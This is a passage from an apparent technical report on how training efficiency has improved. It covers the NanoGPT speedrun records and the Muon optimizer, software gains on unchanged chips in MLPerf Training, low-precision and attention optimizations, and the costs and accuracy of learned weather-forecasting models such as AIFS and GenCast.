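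OpenAI might have saved much of that computation by collecting more pages of the same quality. Gundlach therefore disagrees with the view that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. He thinks how developers use their data matters more, and suspects that better text alone, at a fixed dataset size, accounts for a factor of 2 to 4.

The factor also depends on how long training lasts. Gundlach describes training curves from FineWeb's developers in which the better text saves a lot of computation early. The saving then stays roughly constant for a while before growing again. A factor from a short run may therefore be wrong for a much longer one.

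Byrnes's factor of 8 for data is higher, partly because he is thinking of a different measure. He argues that better data should greatly improve scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as those in CORE, but only slightly improve prediction of a fixed body of ordinary text. By that argument, the saving might be much smaller than 600-fold if nanochat had to match GPT-2's loss on WebText.

Gundlach raises a similar concern about HellaSwag, that FineWeb-Edu may only be closer to what the test requires, rather than better training text in general. The same could be true of CORE, since pages chosen for their educational value are good preparation for school science questions. Contestants can also try several datasets and keep the one with the highest CORE score, which may favour text that resembles the tests even more closely.

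The 2019 baseline is also uncertain. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) bases the cost of the original run on a Reddit thread and a model card, a short description published with a model. If OpenAI used 32 single chips instead of 32 four-chip devices, the run cost only about $11,000 at Google's prices. The cost would then have fallen by a factor of about 150, and the gain at equal peak speed would be 23 instead of 94. With ten passes over WebText, this smaller machine would have run at 47% utilization, which is more typical than the larger machine's 12%. But Tom's Hardware reports that the 2019 run cost $256 an hour, which matches the price of 32 four-chip devices.

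CORE did not exist in 2019, so OpenAI could not have aimed to reach a particular CORE score with as little training as possible. Developers using nanochat can plan a run that ends just above GPT-2's score of 0.2565. GPT-2 may have come close to that score well before its training ended, as AlexNet nearly reached its final accuracy with a third of its passes left. If so, the comparison overstates how much methods have improved.

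## The NanoGPT speedrun: the same eight chips, from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds

Much of the uncertainty about GPT-2's training cost comes from the 2019 run, because OpenAI never reported how many passes it made over the text. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible, avoids this problem. Every contestant uses eight H100s, trains on the same text and has to reach the same loss, and almost every record comes with its code and training log. The name comes from NanoGPT, an older training program by Karpathy from which the contest's code descends.

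METR counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time by a factor of 31, from 45 minutes to 86 seconds. The chips stayed the same, so the whole speedup counts as a gain on existing hardware.

### The rules and the records

Keller Jordan, who also set CIFAR-10 records, founded the contest. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) gives the rules. Contestants must use a fixed stream of tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, but they may change the batch size, the passage length and the network. The finished model must have an average loss of 3.28 or less on about 10.5 million held-out tokens.

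Two runs of the same program end with slightly different losses. Contestants therefore have to submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss meets the target of 3.28. A method whose true average was above 3.28 would pass less than one time in a hundred. Entries that only make the code faster are exempt.

The recorded times exclude compilation, which translates the program into instructions for the chips. This takes about seven minutes the first time, several times as long as the training. Producing a model therefore takes longer than the recorded 86 seconds, but the times can still be used to compare the speed of training methods. In early 2025 the organisers banned a compiler setting that saved 3 seconds of training but required 25 minutes of untimed preparation.

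The table gives the main records and the time that each one beat. The last row comes from METR and the others from *Modded-NanoGPT*.

| Date | Minutes | Previous record | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 | – | Karpathy's copy of the smallest GPT-2 |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 | 45 | Better-tuned update size, newer encoding of word order |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | 31.4 | The Muon optimizer |
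| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | 22.3 | Several newer design choices for the network |
| 6 November 2024 | 8.2 | 10.8 | Connections that skip layers |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | 7.2 | Attention restricted to windows |
| 4 December 2024 | 4.41 | 4.66 | Value embeddings |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 | 3.14 | Changes to attention and Muon |
| 3 September 2025 | 2.73 | 2.81 | Faster attention code, new window schedule |
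| 24 October 2025 | 2.35 | 2.36 | NorMuon, a variant of Muon |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | – | Last record in METR's count |

The time has kept falling since then. In June 2026, Wang (2026) announced that the company Recursive had completed a run in 77.34 seconds, beating the previous record of 79.7 seconds. The calculations below stop at March 2026.

The rules fix the model's size less strictly than the chips and the target. In November 2024 they required 124 million active parameters per token, according to the copy in BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, but the later list of rules omits that requirement. Contestants have also added large tables of parameters that take almost no arithmetic to use, so recent models are bigger than the original even though they train much faster.

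### Muon

An optimizer is the rule that turns the slopes from the backward pass into parameter updates. The usual choice, Adam, scales the update for each parameter separately. Muon instead adjusts the update for each large matrix of parameters as a whole.

A matrix in a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. It stretches its input by different factors along a set of perpendicular directions. The update to a matrix is also a matrix, with its own directions and stretch factors, and a few of the factors are often much larger than the rest. In that case, an ordinary update mostly changes how the layer responds to a few kinds of input. Muon keeps the directions but brings all the factors close to 1, which is called orthogonalizing the update. The layer then changes about as much along directions with a weak signal as along those with a strong one.

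The standard way to find the directions and factors is too slow to use at every training step. Muon gets around this with the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications, the operation GPUs do best. The computer first divides the update by its overall size, so that no factor exceeds 1. It then performs five rounds of multiplication, each of which turns every factor *s* into

3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵

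The computer never has to find the factors themselves. Multiplying a matrix by its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped) and then by the matrix again cubes every factor and leaves the directions alone. One more such pair of multiplications gives the fifth power. Here is the calculation for two directions, one with a factor 50 times as large as the other:

| Round | Weak direction | Strong direction |
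|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

After five rounds the strong direction is only about 10% larger. With these coefficients, the factors would keep moving between about 0.68 and 1.13 in further rounds, without settling at exactly 1. Jordan and colleagues accepted this to get a large first coefficient, which makes small factors grow quickly, and found that the remaining variation hardly affected training.

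They estimate that Adam needs about 1.5 times as much training text as Muon, and that Muon adds less than 2% to the running time. The first record with Muon was 1.26 times as fast as the one before. Part of the gap between 1.5 and 1.26 may be due to the early version using the chips inefficiently, since spreading Muon's extra work over the eight chips later cut the time from 15.2 minutes to 13.1.

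Among updates that stretch any input by no more than a given amount, the orthogonalized update lowers the loss fastest, at least for small steps. This doesn't prove that limiting the stretch is the best way to train a network, so the evidence for Muon is mainly experimental. Jordan and colleagues worked out many of its details by trial and error in the CIFAR-10 contest.

### Windows, lookup tables and batches

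In attention, the network compares each token with earlier ones, so looking further back takes more work. Karpathy's copy compared each token with everything before it in a passage of 1,024 tokens. In November 2024 a contestant switched to much longer passages but limited the comparison to a window of recent tokens, using a new PyTorch feature to skip the unneeded calculations. The time fell from 7.2 minutes to 5.03. Five days later another contestant cut the time by a further 7% by starting with a small window and widening it during training.

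*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the more elaborate schedule that contestants used by autumn 2025. Eight of the ten attention layers had a short window and the other two a long one:

| Stage | Short window (tokens) | Long window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| First third of training | 128 | 384 |
| Second third | 384 | 896 |
| Last third | 640 | 1,408 |
| After training | 768 | 2,560 |

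A small window probably does little harm early in training, when the network is still learning common words and short phrases. Each time the windows widen, the program adjusts the numbers that encode the distance between tokens. The last widening adds little training time because the network never trains at that length. The long-window layers still worked at distances that did not occur in training. The scheme saves an estimated 4 seconds.

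Value embeddings give the attention layers more information with almost no extra computation. When attention links one token to an earlier one, it passes on a list of numbers, called the value, computed from the earlier token and its surroundings. By the middle of the network, it may be hard to tell from the value which token it came from. A value embedding is an extra table with one learned list of numbers for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the network mixes the matching list into the value. At GPT-2's width of 768 numbers, one such table adds 38 million parameters, almost a third of the original model. But the network looks up only one list per token, and the lookup requires no multiplication.

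Record 62 applied the same idea to pairs of neighbouring tokens. "New" and "York" together mean something that neither token means alone, and a network normally has to compute that meaning in its layers. A table of all pairs would need 2.5 billion rows, so the contestant used a hash function, a fixed formula that assigns each pair to a row in a much smaller table, and added the row's numbers to the data in each layer. Some unrelated pairs have to share a row, and the network must learn to compensate. METR calls the record a new idea, although it combines hashed tables from 2017 with work by the AI company DeepSeek.

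Contestants have also changed the batch size. A large batch gives each update a more reliable direction but uses more text. Small batches are usually enough early in training, when almost any sensible update lowers the loss, so one record increased the batch size in three phases during the run. Batches have also become smaller overall, from about 510,000 tokens per update in Karpathy's copy (19,560 updates over 10 billion tokens) to 262,144 in the autumn 2025 program.

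Different parts of one model can use different batch sizes too. The tables that turn tokens into numbers and the final layer that scores every possible next token have parameters for the whole vocabulary, so the chips take a long time to exchange updates for them. The autumn 2025 program updates these parts only every second step, using the sum of the slopes from both steps. This halves the number of exchanges and saves about 4 seconds.

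Changing how the program cuts the text into passages saved another 3 seconds. Some FineWeb documents have up to 70,000 tokens, so a single document could fill a quarter of a batch. The newer program gives each chip the first 2,048 tokens of at least 16 documents. The organisers accepted this as a change of passage length, but the model now trains on the openings of documents, so the text differs slightly from that in the earliest runs.

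### Nearly all of the gain is less computation

Gundlach used AI coding tools to estimate the tokens and FLOP behind each record. Computation fell almost exactly in proportion to training time. Everything else, including better utilization and lower-precision arithmetic, sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026. Dividing the 31-fold speedup by 1.1 implies that FLOP fell about 28-fold.

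The token counts that the contest has published support this:

| Date | Training tokens (billions) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 10 | 45 |
| November 2024 | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| February 2025 | 0.73 | 3.0 |

By February 2025 the number of tokens had fallen 13.7 times and the training time 15 times, which again leaves a factor of 1.1 from processing tokens faster. With 124 million active parameters, the time formula gives a utilization of 35% in the first run and 38% in the last. This check is rough because it ignores the arithmetic for attention, which the windows reduced.

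A factor of 1.1 is surprisingly small, because many of the records changed only the code. Upgrading PyTorch, moving more of the numbers to 16 bits and spreading Muon's work over the chips sped up training by a combined factor of 1.33 in three weeks of 2024. Some other changes probably lowered utilization, because fetching rows from tables and combining the outputs of distant layers take time but involve few FLOP. Contestants may have given up much of what they gained from faster code to use methods that learn more from each token. The 1.1 would then be a net figure and would understate how much the work on the code mattered.

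Another reason, according to Gundlach, is that Karpathy's 2024 program was already well optimized and left little room for improvement. His estimate for the contest with a 350-million-parameter model shows a larger gap between the reductions in FLOP and in time, though the reduction in FLOP still explains most of the speedup. The result also depends on the starting date. METR cites Parker Whitfill's estimate of a 707-fold speedup since 2019 on fixed hardware, which includes the move to 16-bit arithmetic and faster attention code.

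### Borrowed ideas and new ones

A METR researcher used an AI coding tool to help sort the records by where the main idea came from. Ideas that contestants took directly from a paper or software library sped up training by a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted from existing work by a factor of 3.0, and ideas that began in the speedrun by a factor of 1.6.

These factors multiply to about 32, which matches the total of 31 apart from rounding. Because they multiply rather than add, their contributions are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where equal factors count equally. On that scale, imported ideas provided a little over half of the speedup, adapted ideas about a third and new ideas about a seventh.

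Muon's first record alone sped up training by a factor of 1.26, so all the other inventions together contributed a factor of about 1.27. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. With that many late inventions, most must have saved only a percent or two each. Once the early contestants had applied published research, the later ones had to find their own improvements to an already fast program.

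METR also rated how hard the ideas were to find. Simple and moderately difficult changes together sped up training by a factor of about 21, and the deeper ideas contributed a further factor of only 1.5. Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR classed none of these as deeper ideas.

The categories involve a good deal of judgement. METR classifies Muon as an invention of the speedrun, but *Modded-NanoGPT* traces Muon's use of Newton–Schulz steps to a 2024 paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, and many other details to the CIFAR-10 contest. Counting Muon as adapted would reduce the factor for new ideas from 1.6 to under 1.3. The records also leave out every idea that failed, so they don't show how much work an improvement takes.

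### The yearly rate

Gundlach calculates that FLOP efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. That rate is the speedrun's 28-fold reduction spread over seven years, but the reduction took only 22 months. Over those months, the rate would be about 6-fold a year, close to the fast end of published estimates for language models.

The choice of period matters so much because the contest started from Karpathy's small copy, which, like his larger one, left out ideas that researchers had found since 2019. It makes sense to spread the gain from those ideas over the years in which researchers found them. But Gundlach's rate spreads the whole gain this way, including the part from ideas that contestants invented after 2024.

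The later records show the rate with most of the backlog of unused published ideas excluded. From February 2025 to March 2026, the time fell from 3.0 minutes to 1.43, a speedup of just under 2 times a year, which is closer to 1.6 than to 6. That rate still depends on how many people took part and how hard they tried, and some published ideas had still not been adopted.

The rate of 1.6 times a year also leaves out gains from better training text, because the contest holds the text fixed. When Gundlach includes the roughly tenfold gain in data use between the original GPT-2 and Karpathy's copy, the rate rises to about 2.2 times a year, which is closer to the 2.8 that Ho and colleagues found for language models in general. However, Gundlach finds the data factor hard to interpret.

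Gundlach also compares his rate of 1.6 times a year with experiments that he and his colleagues ran on methods from different years. At that rate, efficiency should have risen almost sevenfold between 2019 and 2023, but the experiments predict a gain of only 2.85 times. He suspects that some speedrun methods fit this one task too closely and that the experiments missed some useful ideas.

### Do the gains hold for larger models?

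Some of the improvements clearly depend on this particular model and machine. The program has a list of a few dozen numbers that set the strength of various connections. Changing the list's length from 64 to 56 or 72 saved about 1.5 seconds, possibly because of how the eight chips divide it in memory. Nobody fully understands the cause, and there is no reason to expect the same saving elsewhere. Jordan expects some methods not to work at larger scales, especially those that force extra structure on the network. His example is a cap on the scores the network gives to possible next tokens. Lowering this cap from 30 to 15 set a record in January 2025.

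Many individual improvements are also small enough for chance or timing differences to matter. One record in August 2025 cut the time by only 0.3 seconds. Earlier that year, Jordan had retimed a record with a newer version of PyTorch and a small adjustment to the 8-bit arithmetic, and it took a second longer. Statistical tests later showed that two records from May 2025, and probably two others from around the same time, had an average loss of 3.281, just above the target. The rules had exempted these records from testing because contestants had changed only the code. Jordan blamed the adjustment he had made during the retiming and let the results stand. The error did not build up, since the next record met the target. Differences this small can decide who holds a record, but they cannot explain the overall 31-fold speedup.

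The best evidence on whether these gains hold for bigger models comes from the contest's second track, which is based on Karpathy's 350-million-parameter model. That model took 5.8 hours to train. In January 2025 Jordan scaled up the main track's methods and trained an equally good model in 29.3 minutes, 12 times faster. The main track was 15 times faster than its own starting point by then, so most of the gain carried over to a model almost three times as large. Three more months of work raised the second track's speedup to 14 times.

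Jordan had also tried the October 2024 methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, about 2.5 times less than the $576 cost of Karpathy's 24-hour copy. At 124 million parameters, the same methods had made training about 3.5 times faster. The two factors are not strictly comparable, because one is based on a test score and the other on a loss, but they also suggest that much of the gain survives a twelvefold increase in model size. Karpathy provides some independent support, writing in the post quoted by Willison (2026) that many of the improvements in nanochat came from the speedrun's code.

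METR points out that models with over 100 billion parameters, which often have a mixture-of-experts design, may benefit from quite different changes. Muon is the clearest case of a speedrun method that developers use at that scale. They used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large language models from China. The estimate that Muon saves a factor of 1.5 comes from the small model, so it may not apply to these larger ones.

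METR suggests that Muon may be one of the methods that help more in larger runs. Gundlach finds no clear sign that any of the contest's methods do, and finds slightly larger gains for the smaller models. The contest can't settle the question because its runs are millions of times smaller than those used to train the most capable models.

Even methods that work at large scale may not be new to the companies that train large models. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* was written by a contestant who came up with most of the improvements it describes after studying language models in his free time for six months. He expects the AI companies to be well ahead of him. If he is right, part of the speedrun's apparent progress is outsiders rediscovering methods that the companies already use but have not published.

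## MLPerf Training: what better software adds on unchanged chips

The speedrun contestants could change almost everything about the network, and tuning the code added little to their speedup. MLPerf Training, a benchmark for comparing AI hardware, holds the network fixed, so it mainly measures the other terms in the time formula: the number of chips, their speed and how well the software uses them.

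MLCommons, the industry consortium behind MLPerf Training, publishes results twice a year. For each task, it sets a model, a dataset and a target score. Companies report how many minutes their machines took to reach the target, and the entries are peer-reviewed (MLCommons, 2026). In the Closed division, everyone trains the same reference model, as the cloud company CoreWeave explains.

Entrants can still choose some training settings. For pretraining Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Training v5.1 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2025) lists three: the batch size, the size of each update and the length of a warm-up phase. But training must progress much as it does in MLCommons' reference runs, so an entrant can't win with a method that learns far more from each token.

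MLPerf runs are much shorter than real training. The largest task uses DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The fastest run in June 2026 took 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300 chips, which belong to Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. At the 6,338 tokens per second per chip that NVIDIA reports for this model, they would process about 6 billion tokens in that time, fewer than the 10 billion Karpathy used to train the smallest GPT-2.

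### The same chips in successive rounds

To isolate the gain from software, a reader can look for two entries from successive rounds with the same task, chip and number of chips. The 2.02-minute run is from version 6.0 of the benchmark, and NVIDIA cites an MLCommons entry for it (apparently 6.0-0005). For version 6.1, published in November 2026, Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA skaliert bis 10.240 GPUs und Google hält Schritt* reports a time of 1.53 minutes, also on 8,192 GB300s. The speedup is

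2.02 / 1.53 = 1.32

The chips trained 32% faster, which shortened the run by 24%. Hardwareluxx reports general gains on unchanged hardware of about 20% for AMD and 20 to 85% for NVIDIA, depending on the model. The DeepSeek-V3 pair falls within NVIDIA's range. But Hardwareluxx gives no entry numbers for the range or the 1.53 minutes, so the second result in the comparison relies on a press report.

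Some of the 32% may also come from differences between the machines, which can affect training time even when the chips are the same. 快科技's *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026) reports that CoreWeave submitted the June run, but Hardwareluxx doesn't say who submitted the November one. On 256 of NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips, CoreWeave took 17.65 minutes for the same task in version 6.1, while another entry took 16.12. A gap of that size would account for about a third of the measured gain.

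Not every pair shows an improvement. One task fine-tunes Llama 2 70B, an older language model, to summarise government reports. In November 2025, the record NVIDIA listed was 0.40 minutes on 512 Blackwell Ultra chips, the type in the GB300. Seven months later, the best time on 512 of these chips was still 0.4 minutes.

AMD did speed up this task over the same period. Its MI355X chips had needed 10.18 minutes in November 2025. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak et al., 2026) reports a 19% improvement on the same chip, which would bring the time to about 8.6 minutes if that means 19% more speed. For Llama 3.1 8B the gain was 13%. Part of it came from 4-bit arithmetic, which NVIDIA had already used in the previous round, so AMD was partly catching up.

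### More chips and newer chips

Using more chips or newer ones makes a larger difference. The table shows DeepSeek-V3 times from version 6.1, as reported by Hardwareluxx, Google and NVIDIA (2026):

| Chips | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 256 GB300 | 31.96 | 136 |
| 1,024 GB300 | 8.03 | 137 |
| 8,192 GB300 | 1.53 | 209 |
| 10,240 GB300 | 1.38 | 236 |
| 256 Rubin | 16.12 | 69 |
| 1,024 Rubin | 4.14 | 71 |

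Going from 256 to 10,240 GB300s cut training time by a factor of 23 but used 73% more chip-hours. Rubin was nearly twice as fast as the GB300 at equal chip counts. On the other six tasks, NVIDIA's speedups from the new chip ranged from 1.4 to 1.6 times.

AMD's results allow a rough split between hardware and software gains. In June 2026 its MI355X was 3.5 times as fast at fine-tuning Llama 2 70B as the older MI300X had been a year earlier. In November 2025 AMD's engineers had run the same training code on both chips, changing only the settings, and found the MI355X 2.8 times as fast. Dividing 3.5 by 2.8 leaves a factor of 1.25 for a year of software work. Even this factor depends partly on the newer chip, because the 4-bit method uses its circuits for 4-bit numbers.

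Sometimes the record time falls without any visible gain in efficiency. The best time for Llama 3.1 405B fell from 10 to 7.07 minutes between November 2025 and June 2026, but the number of Blackwell chips rose from 5,120 to 8,192, so the faster run used 13% more chip-hours.

For DeepSeek-V3, however, software may have contributed more than extra chips between June and November 2026. The record training time fell from 2.02 minutes to 1.38, a factor of 1.46. That is roughly the 1.32 speedup between the two results on 8,192 chips multiplied by the 1.11 speedup from moving to 10,240 chips.

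### Moving less data

A chip can often do arithmetic faster than its main memory can supply the numbers, so much of the software work goes into moving less data to and from memory. In AMD's two language-model tasks, matrix multiplication takes the most time, followed by attention.

For each token, attention gives every earlier token a score *s* and then takes a weighted average of the earlier tokens' values *v*:

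output = (e^(*s*₁) *v*₁ + e^(*s*₂) *v*₂ + …) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + …)

The passages in the Llama 2 task are up to 8,192 tokens long. A full table of scores for all pairs of tokens would have 67 million entries, and each layer has many such tables. A simple program writes each table to main memory, then reads it back to compute the averages.

FlashAttention avoids storing the table. It loads one block of tokens at a time into a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units and computes the scores there. The top and bottom of the fraction are both sums, so the chip can add each block's share to them, discard the scores, and divide the top by the bottom after the last block. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as it would be with the full table.

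In the backward pass, the chip recalculates the attention scores instead of fetching them from memory, so FlashAttention saves time even though it uses slightly more FLOP. Byrnes writes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the original version apparently sped up some training setups by a factor of three and others by less.

Fusing operations also saves trips to memory. The developer writes a single program that multiplies numbers and rescales them before storing the result, instead of a separate program for each step. Even steps with little arithmetic can be worth rewriting. When AMD's engineers replaced the standard code for one rescaling step in FLUX.1, an image generator, training became 28% faster.

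A chip may also sit idle while it waits for an ordinary processor to send it instructions. To avoid this, developers can record the sequence of operations once and let the chip replay it. This was hard for mixture-of-experts models, because the amount of work for each expert (one of the model's specialised subnetworks) depends on which tokens are sent to it. NVIDIA rewrote the programs so that the chip reads these amounts from its own memory. This change and more fusion together sped up training by over 8% for DeepSeek-V3 and by 93% for GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller model. The smaller model may have gained more because its operations are short, so waiting took up a larger share of its training time.

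### Arithmetic with fewer bits

Training programs used to represent most numbers with 16 bits. With 8 bits, each number takes half as much memory and the chip can do more operations per second. NVIDIA's engineers moved the attention calculation in DeepSeek-V3 to 8-bit arithmetic for MLPerf Training 6.0 and report no loss of quality. AMD's 4-bit circuits are about twice as fast as its 8-bit ones.

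The four-bit format that AMD uses has only eight possible sizes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), each with a plus or minus sign. Every group of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor that multiplies these sizes. If the largest number in a group is 48, the factor is 8. The available sizes are then 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24, 32 and 48, so a 1 in that group rounds to zero.

To reduce this damage, Arunachalam and colleagues first mix the numbers in blocks of 16 with a fixed rotation. A block containing one 48 and fifteen zeros becomes sixteen numbers of size 12, so the scaling factor can be smaller. The rotation cancels out in the multiplication, so it doesn't change the intended result. Randomized rotations failed to keep training stable.

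Llama 3.1 8B reached its target entirely in 4-bit arithmetic, but Llama 2 70B needed to switch to 8-bit partway through. The program keeps an 8-bit copy of that model's parameters in CPU memory and restores it for the switch. In November 2025, AMD's engineers described such switching as a drawback and considered 4-bit training not ready for production. Seven months later, they called their own method production-ready, although one of the two models still needed the switch.

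The 19% gain is far below the doubling in arithmetic speed because only the matrix multiplications run in 4-bit, converting the numbers takes time, and the last part of the run is in 8-bit.

### Communication during calculation

Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers split them across several, which then have to exchange parameters and intermediate results. To keep the chips from sitting idle, developers start each transfer early and run other calculations in the meantime.

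In DeepSeek-V3, tokens move between chips to reach their experts. NVIDIA's program pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another, so the chips can compute on one batch while the other's tokens are being transferred. Improvements to this schedule overlapped nearly all of the transfer time with computation and made training 8% faster. Improvements to expert selection and token transfer added 5%, and dividing the layers more evenly among the chips saved another 4%.

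NVIDIA reports that three months of software work raised the GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion FLOP/s, a factor of 1.27. The separate gains multiply to about the same figure:

1.08 × 1.05 × 1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.27

The close match may be partly luck, since NVIDIA gives no percentage for 8-bit attention. But it shows how several small improvements can combine into a gain as large as the one between benchmark rounds.

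Generalized Tensor Parallelism, which NVIDIA presented in November 2026, applies the overlap in smaller steps. According to the Russian news report *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях*, earlier systems scheduled the exchange of parameters for a whole block of the network. The new system schedules it separately for each matrix multiplication, so the parameters for one multiplication can arrive while the chip works on another.

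NVIDIA tested it on a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters. Tripling the number of GB300 chips from 4,096 to 12,288 increased the arithmetic done per second 2.95 times, so each chip kept 98.2% of its speed. On 256 to 1,024 chips, training ran 1.05 to 1.55 times as fast as with an earlier NVIDIA system, Megatron-FSDP.

The 98.2% scaling efficiency only compares the large cluster with one that was already big, so it doesn't measure utilization. Each chip delivered 1,060 trillion FLOP/s in the largest run, compared with 1,258 trillion in a test on 512 chips with passages of 8,000 tokens. The settings may have differed, but speed per chip probably fell more before 4,096 chips than after. These figures measure arithmetic speed rather than the time to reach a target loss. In the MLPerf results for DeepSeek-V3, which do measure time to a target, speed per chip on 8,192 GB300s was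 only 66% of that on 1,024.

### The ceiling

Byrnes argues that such gains cannot continue indefinitely on one machine, because utilization can't exceed 100% and a number can't have fewer than one bit. He guesses that tuning a fixed setup might speed it up by a factor of 20 if the first version was careless, and perhaps by a factor of 3 even after many months, but not tenfold every two years forever. If utilization started at a typical 35%, a 1.32-fold gain every five months would bring it to 100% in about 19 months.

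The limit applies to a particular chip, cluster and model, and developers keep replacing all three. A new chip does arithmetic faster, so the same delay in moving data wastes more of its capacity. Larger clusters spend more time communicating, and new kinds of model may not suit existing software. GPT-OSS 20B, new to the benchmark in version 6.0, gained 93% from work on one kind of bottleneck, while the record for the older Llama 2 task on 512 chips did not change. According to an AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's post on version 6.1, newer software has cut Rubin's training times on three tasks, in reruns that MLCommons has not verified.

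Byrnes accepts that this work never ends, but compares it to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the runners must keep running just to stay in place. Suppose a company trains at 60% utilization, buys more chips and drops to 40%, then rewrites its software and returns to 60%. The new software makes training 1.5 times faster on the enlarged cluster, but compared with the original cluster, speed has grown only as much as the number of chips. Anyone who counts both the added chips and the factor of 1.5 as progress counts the same gain twice.

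## Analysis tasks outside model-building: weather forecasts and tabular data

Many claims that deep learning has cut weeks of analysis to hours are about trained networks, which can produce results faster than older methods, rather than about faster training. Weather forecasting and prediction from tabular data are good tests of these claims because researchers have timed both the old and new methods.

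A physics-based global weather forecast takes about an hour on part of a supercomputer, and a trained network produces one in minutes. Tuning a conventional model for a table can take hours, and a trained network can skip that step. Training the networks took longer than either of the older calculations: four weeks for the weather model GraphCast and two weeks for TabPFN, which predicts from tables.

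### Two ways to compute a forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based model and a learned model side by side. The physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), divides the atmosphere into cells about 9 km across and stores the temperature, wind and humidity in each. It uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how these values change over a few minutes, then repeats the calculation, so a ten-day forecast takes more than a thousand steps. Simplified formulas approximate the effects of anything smaller than a cell, such as a single cloud.

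The learned model is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which Lang, Alexe and colleagues introduced in *AIFS* (2024). Its network takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. The program then feeds that prediction back in as the current state, so a ten-day forecast takes only 40 steps. The grid is also coarser, with points about 31 km apart.

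AIFS replaces only the calculation that predicts future weather from current conditions. According to ECMWF (2025), AIFS and the physics-based model start from the same estimate of those conditions, which combines an earlier short forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships and ground stations. ECMWF still needs its physics-based system to produce that estimate.

*AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. The first used ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, for 1979 to 2022. It ran for 260,000 updates of 16 examples each, or about 65 passes over the 44 years. The loss was the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual values. The second stage, of 7,900 updates, trained the network to forecast from its own predictions, at first one step ahead and eventually twelve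 steps, or three days, ahead.

Training took about three days on A100s. There were probably 64 of them, because each update used 16 examples and each copy of the network occupied four chips. A ten-day forecast then takes about two and a half minutes on one A100. For comparison, *Data-driven ensemble forecasting with the AIFS* (Alexe, Lang and colleagues) reports that one IFS forecast takes about an hour on 96 server processors.

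### Where the learned model is better and worse

Moldovan and colleagues tested AIFS on 2023, a year outside its training data. For pressure patterns and temperature over the Northern Hemisphere three to ten days ahead, AIFS had a 12 to 24 hour advantage over the IFS, so its six-day forecast was about as accurate as an IFS forecast for 5 to 5.5 days ahead. The advantage for daily rainfall was about one day.

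AIFS did worse than the IFS on heavy rain. It predicted too few days with more than 10 mm, and the IFS was better at identifying which days would exceed that amount. AIFS also predicted too many partly cloudy skies and too few clear or overcast ones.

Moldovan and colleagues attribute these errors largely to the loss function. Suppose 20 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, with equal probability, and none on the other. A forecast that puts all 20 mm on one town has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 800 if it is wrong, or 400 on average. A forecast of 10 mm for both always has an error of 200, so training favours it, although neither town will get 10 mm. The coarser grid blurs local extremes further.

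One remedy is to train the network to produce a range of possible outcomes. ECMWF's ensemble version, AIFS ENS, makes 51 slightly different forecasts each run. When it became operational in July 2025, ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on many measures, including surface temperature. ECMWF also called the 9 km physics-based ensemble indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere to the rest of the Earth system.

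Google DeepMind's learned models also do well against the IFS. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues, 2026) compares five-day forecasts of the pressure pattern about 5.5 km above the ground. It scores each model by 1/(1 + *ξ*), where *ξ* is the model's mean squared error divided by that of a forecast that always gives the average for the time of year. DeepMind's GenCast scores 0.907 and the IFS 0.878, so GenCast's squared error is about 26% lower. The comparison uses ERA5 as the truth, which may slightly favour models trained on it.

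*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes FGN, a later DeepMind model. FGN beat GenCast on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and forecast length, improving a score for probabilistic forecasts by an average of 6.5%.

### How many forecasts repay the training

Training pays for itself once the energy saved on forecasts exceeds the energy spent on training. The number of forecasts this takes is

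*n* = *E*(training) / (*E*(physics forecast) − *E*(learned forecast))

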